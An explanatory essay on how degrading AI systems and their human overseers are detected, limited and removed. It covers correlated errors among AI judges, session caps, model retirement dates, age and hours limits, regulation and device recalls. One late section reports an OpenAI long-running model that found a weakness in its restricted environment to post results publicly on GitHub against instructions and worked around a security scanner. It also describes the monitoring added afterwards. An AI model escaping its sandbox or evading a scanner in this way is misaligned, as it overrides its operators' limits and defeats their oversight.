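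Chief Justice John Roberts transferred the complaint to the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta that August, and the public learned of the transfer on 6 October. Newman now has another chance to argue for reinstatement, as Perez (2026) reports in *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not she's mentally fit*. Kass (2026), in *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer*, says this is the neutral evaluation she had long wanted, but that lawyers worry the process won't be transparent. A House Republican has introduced a bill in response to the case, according to Law360's *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*.

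An employer of AI overseers has more options, because it can usually move a reviewer to other work without a constitutional dispute. But peer reports could be biased there too. If most of a team has become complacent, a careful reviewer who blocks more actions may look slow or difficult, and colleagues may sincerely report the wrong person. The employer should have somebody outside the team investigate, and compare the reviewer's seeded-case results with everyone else's. If the whole team already takes the same test, nobody can object that the employer invented it for one person.

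### AI judges that make the same mistakes

An AI system that reviews another has no job or friendship to protect, and it can read far more of the output than a person can. Developers often have one language model grade another's work, and some combine the verdicts of several models. But combining verdicts won't correct a mistake that most of the models make.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make errors together. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's, while 1 means that they always err together. The researchers estimate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for n judges with an average correlation of ρ gives the same result:

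n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8. Even hundreds of judges with the same average correlation would therefore provide less information than five independent ones.

The correlation also makes a second reviewer less useful. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faulty replies. If they err independently, both miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.21, the share is

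0.2² + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 7.4%

so nearly twice as many faults get past both.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different suppliers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but not when the calculation allowed for shared errors. An operator who ignored the shared errors could roll back a sound update because ten judges seemed to agree that it was worse.

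Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well general language models and decision models grade work against written criteria. Decision models are cheaper and faster, but the two kinds made correlated errors, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models. A second decision model, from another supplier, showed a similar pattern and agreed with other AI judges more than with the reference labels. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading or conventions that the criteria left out. Disagreement among the human raters may also explain some of the apparent errors.

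AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores a judge gave models and the models' similarity to the judge. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because less accurate models tend both to deserve lower scores and to resemble a capable judge less. But a significant relation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

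*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own supplier or family.

An AI judge can therefore miss the kind of decline it was meant to detect. Suppose a legal assistant tells a German tenant that an email objection is invalid, and the judge's training data also predate the 2025 amendment. The judge will probably mark the answer correct. The judge should be better at catching a fault that affects only the system under review. For example, if a server fault puts Thai characters in an English reply, a judge running on working servers could easily notice them.

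A judge's preference for similar models can also cause a false alarm. If a company replaces its assistant with an equally accurate model from another family, a judge related to the old assistant may give the new one lower scores. The operator would then see scores fall even though accuracy had not changed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers. Suppose a check finds that the judge accepts 95% of the system's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the system's true accuracy is a, the judge will report

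0.95a + 0.40(1 − a)

When true accuracy is 80%, measured accuracy is 84%, and when true accuracy falls to 70%, measured accuracy falls only to 78.5%. A ten-point decline therefore appears as a 5.5-point decline. The operator can correct for this by solving for true accuracy, but will need more test cases to distinguish the smaller drop from noise. The two acceptance rates can also change when the system or the judge changes, so someone has to measure them again.

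### Reviewing the Claude Code bug again

A reviewer can also miss a fault because it doesn't see enough of the system. Code reviews missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026. The bug arose from how Claude Code's context management interacted with the API and with extended thinking, the feature that lets Claude reason at length before it answers.

Anthropic re-ran its Code Review tool on the faulty changes with the code repositories needed for full context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 still missed it. The company says it is adding support for extra repositories in future reviews.

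The result suggests that a better model and fuller context can help, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic already knew the changes were faulty. The company did not report how many sound changes each model flagged, and a reviewer that objected to everything would also have found this bug. Anthropic also did not say whether Opus 4.7 could have found the bug without the additional code, so it is unclear how much the context itself helped.

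Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, six days after fixing the bug, so customers could not have used that model to find it in time. But when a better reviewer becomes available, operators can easily run it on recent changes as well as new ones, starting with any that preceded a rise in complaints.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Colleagues share an employer with the people they assess, and AI judges may share training with the systems they grade. An outside evaluator based inside a company could see some of what its staff see while depending less on the staff's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company would host such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

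It is too soon after the pledges to know whether this arrangement catches declines sooner, and much will depend on the terms. An evaluator who sees only new models before release won't notice a server fault six months later or a team that has stopped reading its warnings. To notice such problems, the evaluator would need records of incidents and of changes to deployed products, as well as the results of tests on overseers.

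Evaluators would also need to be able to report a problem without the consent of the managers responsible for it. If the company can end an evaluator's contract or access at any time, the evaluator has much the same reason to keep quiet as a doctor who depends on a colleague for referrals.

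## When is a fixed limit better than a judgement of fitness?

If US federal judges had to retire at 75, Judge Newman would have left the court in 2002, and nobody would have needed to accuse her, test her or rule on her health. But the court would also have lost the nearly two decades of work she did before the first health problem cited in the complaint against her.

A fixed limit works even when nobody can detect a decline, and it doesn't depend on colleagues to report one. It leaves little to dispute, because a date of birth or a count of messages is easy to establish. It is also hard to influence in an individual case, since a manager can assess a favourite reviewer leniently but can't change the reviewer's age.

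A limit also keeps an undetected decline from lasting longer than one term. If a decline is equally likely to begin at any point in the term, it lasts half the term on average before the limit ends it. With a one-year term, that is six months, which is a long time to leave a bad system running. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 began and ended within seven weeks, so a yearly limit would probably have made no difference to them.

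The other objections are that a fixed limit removes people and systems that are still fit and keeps unfit ones until the date arrives. Whoever sets the limit has to base it on an average, and individuals can differ greatly from that average.

How much these objections matter depends on what happens at the limit. Some limits restore performance, as when a tired reviewer goes home and comes back rested or an agent starts a new session. Applying such a limit unnecessarily wastes a little time. Other limits end service permanently, as a retirement age does, and applying one to a fit person loses all the work they could still have done.

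### Weighing a limit against a test

Suppose that when the limit arrives, a share q of the people or systems are degraded. An employer could end service for all of them, or test them and remove only those that fail. The test has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. Let K be the cost of keeping a degraded one, and L the cost of removing or interrupting a sound one. The limit then costs (1 − q)L on average, and the test costs q(1 − s)K + (1 − q)fL. Leaving aside the cost of running the test, the limit is better when

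(1 − q)(1 − f)L < q(1 − s)K

In the earlier example of clinicians aged 70, 5% are impaired, and the test flags 80% of the impaired and 10% of the sound. The condition becomes 0.855L < 0.01K, so compulsory retirement would be better only if keeping an impaired clinician did more than 85 times as much harm as losing a sound one.

Long chat sessions are close to the opposite case. In the 100-turn dialogues with a full transcript, Şenol found that detectors watching anything other than accuracy caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns. Suppose half of all sessions are degraded at some point, and the best available monitor has a sensitivity of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Restarting every session is then better than relying on the monitor if continuing a degraded session does even 7% more harm than needlessly restarting a sound one. Restarts usually do so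 little harm that this condition is easy to meet.

### Session limits

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

To support the cap, Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, it attributed the problem to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. This gap in testing was a good reason for a fixed limit, which Microsoft could impose immediately, before it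 had any test for the confusion.

The same figures suggest that five turns was stricter than necessary for most people. Within days, many users asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the cap to six turns and added a counter so users could see the limit coming. By June it allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Because users couldn't argue that their own session deserved an exception, they pressed Microsoft to change the rule.

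Şenol's results for GPT-4o-mini give a rough idea of what a cap can achieve. Suppose each new session begins with a correct statement of the current situation, and accuracy then falls as it did in the 100-turn dialogues with a full transcript. Over 100 turns, average accuracy would be

| Cap | Restarts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14% |
| 20 turns | 4 | 34% |
| 5 turns | 19 | 61% |

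Newer models could probably run longer before they needed a restart. The right cap therefore changes with the model, and an operator who keeps an old cap may interrupt users for no benefit.

Agent products now tend to avoid a hard stop, because a coding task can take hours and the user doesn't want to explain it again every five turns. Instead, the harness shortens the conversation and continues. OpenAI (2026) offers this as a managed service in its Agents API, which keeps a session going across turns and compacts (summarises) the context when it grows too long.

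Compaction is a weaker remedy than a restart from a verified state, because the model may write an error into its own summary. Codex lost accuracy each time it compressed a long conversation. Automatic clearing can also go wrong, as when a bug made Claude Code forgetful.

When a task's state can be written down, as with a budget or a stock list, Şenol recommends keeping it in a verified store outside the conversation and sending it with each request. This cut the text sent to the model at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The harness in effect restarts the session at every turn, so no one has to choose a cap on session length.

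A harness could also restart only when something looks wrong. Şenol describes a method called ERGO, which rebuilds the prompt when the model's next-word predictions suddenly become less certain. This might avoid many needless restarts, but it again depends on detecting degradation, and Şenol's experiments did not test the drop in certainty as a signal.

### Retirement dates for models

Developers also withdraw whole models on set dates. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it may retire each active model. For Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, that date is 16 April 2027.

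Customers would be wise to plan for the minimum notice. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement date announced since December 2025. Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, retired exactly one year later.

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each got six months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although they appear to be generally available models. A user on the OpenAI community forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

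Anthropic says it currently retires models to ensure capacity for new ones, so these retirement dates have little to do with whether a model still works. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones, which could be a reason to stop using them before they are retired, but it gave no measurements.

OpenAI's retirement dates also differ between its products. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API. The table also includes GPT-5.1, from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and o3, from The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026).

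| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, but people using an API key could keep it. How people sign in doesn't affect whether the model is fit for use. A company therefore shouldn't conclude that a model has degraded because it is missing from ChatGPT, or that it is sound because it is still in the API.

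Retirement dates remove some models that have fallen behind, such as those whose training predates a change in the law, but they also remove models that still suit a customer's work. OpenAI's fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, shut down with the model they are based on, so a customer may lose a model it spent months training to sort its letters correctly.

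The replacement can also be worse for a particular job. In the AgingBench experiment, a newer model badly damaged a memory that its predecessor had maintained. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch, which is a good time for a paired test. Customers have to run the test before the retirement date, because they can't use the old model afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model also prevents researchers from making such comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but customers can't use them.

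Even these limits have exceptions. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. It also once restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users objected to losing it.

### Approvals that lapse

An operator can put a limit on its approval of a system instead of on the system itself. The approval expires on a set date, and the system stops unless somebody tests it again and renews the approval. This combines a fixed limit with a scheduled review. Its main advantage is that somebody notices a missed renewal because the system stops, whereas a system keeps running after a missed annual review.

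Similarly, under Part 53, a nuclear reactor operator who doesn't finish the requalification examination has to leave licensed duties. Hospitals might benefit from a comparable rule for AI, because those that don't know whether they monitor their models after launch would have to find out.

An approval's term should depend on how fast the system can decline and how much harm it can do before the next test. An undetected decline lasts half a term on average, so replacing yearly approvals with three-month ones would cut that average from six months to six weeks, but would require four times as many tests. An approval could also lapse early if the model, the harness or the relevant law changes, because the operator would then already have a reason to test.

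Renewal can become a formality. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and a manager with 200 approvals to renew by the end of the month may well renew nearly all of them too. Requiring a fresh test result with each renewal would help, because the manager would need evidence as well as a signature. The operator also needs to plan for what happens when an approval lapses. A hospital can't switch off the system that sorts its referral letters if nobody is available to sort them by hand.

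### Limits on hours

For people, the limits that restore performance are mostly limits on working time. US rules let the driver of a goods lorry drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. An inspector only has to read the driver's log, not judge whether the driver is tired. Drivers may not be good judges of their own tiredness, and those paid by the mile have a reason to keep driving.

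Fixed limits also suit people who oversee AI. Fading attention returns after rest, so a needless break wastes only a few minutes. Testing whether one reviewer's attention has faded would take dozens of seeded cases, and the shift would be over long before the employer had a result.

An employer can still use seeded cases to set the limit, by pooling everyone's results. Suppose 20 reviewers each see 12 fake dangerous actions a day, spread evenly over eight hours. Over 20 working days, they would see a total of 600 fakes in each hour of the shift. If they catch about 80%, the difference in catch rate between any two hours has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A fall of six points between the first hour and the fourth would therefore be clear within a month, and the employer could then move everyone to another task after three hours without having to decide which reviewers were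 tired.

Shorter watches mean more handovers, and a handover can lose information, just as restarting a session can. If a reviewer has noticed that an agent keeps asking for access to the payroll files, the next reviewer needs to know. Written notes on open concerns would reduce this problem, but the employer should count the time they take as a drawback of shorter watches.

Limits on hours also don't help with slower kinds of decline. A well-rested reviewer can still trust the system too much or have forgotten how to do the work without it.

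### Retirement ages

Retirement ages are meant to guard against permanent decline, and they are most common where a mistake could kill many people. In 2007 Congress raised the age limit for US airline pilots from 60 to 65. This allowed pilots who were 60 that year to fly for up to five more years, although they had become no fitter. Any single age limit is somewhat arbitrary because people decline at different ages.

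In 1972 Congress set the retirement age for air traffic controllers at 56 but allowed exemptions up to 61 for those with exceptional skills and experience. Such exemptions keep some capable controllers whom a strict limit would force out. But they again require evidence about individuals, and they can let a manager favour a friend or keep someone because the tower is short of staff.

Federal judges have no retirement age, while many US states set one for their own judges. Courts have a particular reason to prefer a fixed age, because it applies to judges whatever their opinions. If colleagues can remove a judge for being unfit, they can also use that power against a judge whose opinions they dislike, as Newman's lawyers allege her colleagues did.

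An employer of people who oversee AI has less reason to want an age limit, because it can test their work directly and move a reviewer to other work without threatening anyone's independence. A general age limit could also bring a discrimination claim like the one against Yale New Haven.

### Patient deaths and the age of physicians

An age limit is based on the assumption that older people do the job worse on average. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) tested this for hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating patients admitted to hospital. The study covered 18,854 doctors and 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 and over between 2011 and 2014.

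Hospitalists work in scheduled shifts, so the doctor a patient gets depends largely on the day of admission. This makes it less likely that older doctors' patients had higher death rates because they were sicker. Patients of older and younger doctors were similar to begin with, and the researchers also compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' diagnoses, other illnesses, age and income.

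| Age of doctor | Patients who died within 30 days | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 10.7–10.9% |
| In their forties | 11.1% | 11.0–11.3% |
| In their fifties | 11.3% | 11.1–11.5% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% | 11.6–12.5% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 1.3 percentage points. If age or something correlated with it caused the gap, one more patient would survive for every 77 who moved from a doctor aged 60 or over to one under 40. That is a large effect for a difference between doctors in the same hospital.

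The 12.1% average is still weak support for making doctors retire at 60, because it doesn't show how many older doctors have declined. All of them may have declined slightly, or four in five may be as good as doctors in their fifties, with a patient death rate of 11.3%, while the fifth has a rate of 15.3%. Both cases give the same average, but in the second, an age limit would remove four good doctors for each one who has declined.

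The link with age also depended on how many patients a doctor treated. Tsugawa and colleagues divided doctors into three groups by their estimated admissions per year and calculated, for each group, how much the odds of a patient dying rose with every ten years of the doctor's age.

| Admissions per year | Odds ratio per ten years of age (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 90 | 1.19 (1.14 to 1.23) |
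| About 90 to 200 | 1.06 (1.03 to 1.09) |
| More than about 200 | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) |

Among doctors with few patients, a patient death rate of 11% would rise to about 12.8% if the doctor were ten years older. Among doctors with many patients, death rates did not detectably differ with age, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a large difference. These busy doctors also had the lowest patient death rate overall. A rule that retired every doctor at 60 would therefore remove busy doctors whose patients do no worse than those of their younger colleagues.

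The researchers suggest that constant practice may keep older doctors' skills up. But declining skill may also lead to less practice, because doctors who are losing their skills may cut back or their hospitals may give them fewer patients. The study compares doctors of different ages at one time, so part of the gap may come from training. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, and many older hospitalists began as primary care doctors. If training is the reason, today's young hospitalists may do just as well at 60 as they do now. Tsugawa and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

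### Limits based on recent practice

The pattern among busy doctors suggests a different kind of limit. A hospital could require doctors of any age to have treated a minimum number of patients in the past year, and ask those who fall short to work under supervision until they catch up. This keeps most of the advantages of a fixed limit, since a count of patients is easy to check and nobody has to accuse a colleague. It is also less wasteful than a retirement age, because doctors who fall below the minimum can return to unsupervised work.

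Whether a minimum number of patients for older doctors would work depends on why busy older doctors do well. If practice maintains skill, the rule gives doctors the practice they need. If doctors see fewer patients because they are declining, the rule would at first identify many of them, but more practice wouldn't restore their skill. Some would also take on more patients than they do now to avoid supervision. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore keep tracking patients' outcomes.

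For AI overseers, the main difficulty is choosing what to count. A reviewer who approves 400 actions a day has plenty of recent practice at approving, but may be getting worse at noticing danger. A minimum number of approvals would reward speed. The employer should count the work the reviewer might have to do without help, such as stopping a simulated agent or checking a contract with the AI off.

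An employer could, for instance, let people take charge of an emergency stop only if they have completed a shutdown exercise in the past 90 days. Anyone whose 90 days run out would leave the rota until they had done another exercise, which might take an afternoon. The right interval is uncertain, because nobody has measured how quickly people lose this skill, but a mistake would be easy to correct. The employer can shorten the interval if people regularly fail the exercise after 90 days, or try a longer one if nearly everyone passes easily.

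## Who can remove a degraded system or overseer, and what takes its place?

When an approval lapses or a reviewer fails a shutdown exercise, someone has to take the system or the reviewer out of service, and someone or something else has to do the work. An operator can limit what a system does or stop using it, and an employer can retrain a reviewer or dismiss them. A measure that is easy to reverse can be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent one.

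In the earlier example of the agency's monthly check, 30 of the 78 flags were correct, so a flagged system has a 38% chance of being degraded. If leaving a degraded system running does harm H per day, and doing without a system costs C per day, the agency should suspend a flagged system during the investigation when

0.38H > C

that is, when the daily harm is more than about 2.6 times the daily cost. If the agency permanently retired every flagged system instead, most of those it lost would be sound.

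### Measures for systems

The table lists the main measures from mildest to most severe. The entries describe typical cases, and contracts or laws can change who decides.

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict: limit the tasks or users, or add checks | The operator | A decline in one kind of work | Hours | Yes |
| Roll back | Whoever controls the part that changed | A recent change that may be to blame | Hours to weeks | Yes, while both versions exist |
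| Suspend | The operator or the supplier | A credible sign of serious harm | At once, if there is a fallback | Yes |
| Retire | The supplier, or an operator for its own use | A tested replacement | Weeks to months | Only if someone keeps the model and can run it |
| Recall: correct or take back copies that customers hold | The supplier, sometimes under a legal duty | A fault in those copies | Months to years | Usually only by supplying a corrected version |

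Restricting a degraded system can work better than suspending it. In the earlier hospital example, the system sorted 98% of typed referral letters correctly but only 78% of scans, and its overall accuracy fell to 90% when scans rose to 40% of the total. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive each day, and clerks sort 40 an hour with 95% accuracy.

| Response | Letters sorted correctly | Clerks' time per day |
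|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 90% | None |
| Send the scans to clerks | 96.8% | 10 hours |
| Suspend the system | 95% | 25 hours |

The restriction is the most accurate option and takes less than half the labour of a suspension, but the hospital can choose it only after learning that scans are the problem. Until then, it must either leave the system running or suspend it.

Rolling back a change often takes less diagnosis than fixing it. For example, Anthropic reversed a change to Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug. But a customer can reverse only its own changes. If the supplier's new model is the problem and the old one is no longer available, the customer has to restrict the system, suspend it or switch suppliers.

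### Measures for overseers

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The manager | A lower score with a cause that practice can fix | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Reassign, or supervise closely | The manager | A lower score on one task | The same day | Yes |
| Suspend | Somebody outside the team | A sign that continued work is dangerous | The same day | Yes, but it may harm the person's reputation |
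| Dismiss | The employer, after a hearing | Repeated failures that other measures did not fix | Weeks to months, or years if contested | Rarely |

The mildest measure isn't always the right first step. Retraining won't help a reviewer whose eyesight is failing, but dismissing a reviewer who is only tired would lose a capable person. At Yale New Haven, 12 of the 18 clinicians whose tests showed deficits kept working under close supervision.

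People, unlike software, also have a claim to fair treatment. A reviewer facing dismissal should be able to see the evidence and answer it, and someone other than the accuser should decide. Judge Newman's suspension shows how long a dispute can last when the people who raised the concern also rule on it.

Fair treatment also means allowing for chance. In the earlier test with 69 seeded cases, 4% of reviewers who still caught 90% of dangerous actions would fail by bad luck. In a team of 50 sound reviewers, that is two people. If the employer required a second failure on new cases before dismissing anyone, the chance of wrongly dismissing a sound reviewer would fall to

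0.04² = 0.16%

or about one in 600. The second test would also let more declines through. A reviewer who had slipped to 80% would fail each test about 75% of the time, and both only 56% of the time. The employer can reduce this problem by having a second person check the reviewer's approvals after the first failure.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

When a high-risk AI system goes wrong, the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which developed the system and put it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out the provider's duty to correct or remove a system, and its *Article 26* covers the deployer's duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the text of Article 72, which covers the provider's monitoring duty. The reporting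 deadlines in the table come from a guide by Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in service | Provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime |
| The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Provider | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| The deployer has reason to think that using the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it | Deployer | Suspend use, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay |
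| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| A serious incident occurs | Provider | Report it within 15 days, or 10 if somebody died, or 2 if it is widespread or severe |

A deployer needs only "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk before suspending it, not proof that it is dangerous. That threshold is sensible because suspension is reversible. But a fall in accuracy isn't necessarily a risk under the Act. If the accuracy of the hospital's letter-sorting system fell from 96% to 94%, the hospital might have no duty to suspend it.

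The duty to suspend also depends on whether the deployer notices the decline. Deployers must monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so vague instructions could leave a decline undiscovered. They must also keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A deployer that deleted logs after six months could not use them to investigate a slow decline that began a year earlier.

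Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an overseer who needs a manager's permission to stop a system may act too late. The article does not require deployers to test overseers regularly, nor does it specify what a deployer should do when an overseer is no longer competent.

None of this binds deployers yet. According to the dates published with *Article 26*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also softened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand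 AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

### US rules for federal agencies

Under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), US federal agencies must safely discontinue any use of high-impact AI that doesn't comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as whether somebody keeps a government benefit. The memorandum, dated 3 April 2025, gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices, and that deadline has passed.

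The minimum practices require agencies to test the system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and periodically train and assess its operators. Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or the context in which the agency uses it. Agencies must offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and must let people give feedback where appropriate. Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

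The rule on discontinuing AI mainly concerns whether an agency follows the minimum practices, but following them doesn't guarantee that the system works. Vought separately tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level". The minimum practices don't define that level, so each agency needs to write down its own standard before it can apply this requirement.

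Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and they meet certain other conditions. The officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies may therefore find it easiest to exempt the systems they depend on most. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish summaries, to the extent the law allows, so outsiders should be able to see if waivers become routine.

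Rao and colleagues cite the memorandum as a source of continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. They found little on how to monitor, so agencies may have to discontinue AI for failing a requirement that few people know how to meet well.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide the best figures on how often organisations remove or correct AI products already in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through a pathway called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024.

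The study found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. It counts each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate recall, so one underlying problem can produce several. The table lists the main faults, classified from the makers' explanations.

| Fault | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
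| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. First recalls became rarer with time. The share of devices that had never been recalled was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

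Gradual decline would more likely produce the opposite pattern, with recalls becoming more common as devices aged, so many of the recalled devices probably had their faults from the start. However, the figures don't show that decline is rare, because the study leaves out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, and a slow loss of accuracy may never lead to a recall if no hospital measures it.

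Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues had to rely on public summaries, so some devices may have had validation that their makers did not report. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches, but larger companies might also sell more units, giving hospitals more chances to find a fault.

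Recalls can take a long time to finish. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them for more than three years. An open recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals are still using a faulty device.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. An operator could use similar expiring approvals. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The numbers come from the FDA's public database, so others can check them.

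### OpenAI's withdrawal of a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn a model from internal use and later restored it. It withdrew the model because of unauthorised action, not decline, but the case shows how a company can remove a system in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

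In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model instead spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another case, it worked around a security scanner to try to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

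The company paused access to the model, then used the incidents to build new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. Other researchers have measured a similar decline within long sessions.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The pause is reversible and affects only that session.

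Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no catch rate, and the model did not always attempt the same action in the replay, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI then resumed limited internal use and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

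Withdrawing the model was probably easier because it had few users, all inside the company, who had managed without it until recently. But withdrawal could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had far more users, and some were strongly attached to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. OpenAI says some of them needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

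When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more control over personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate how much the model's remaining users wanted it. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the total included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after its return. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% of them could be a lot of people.

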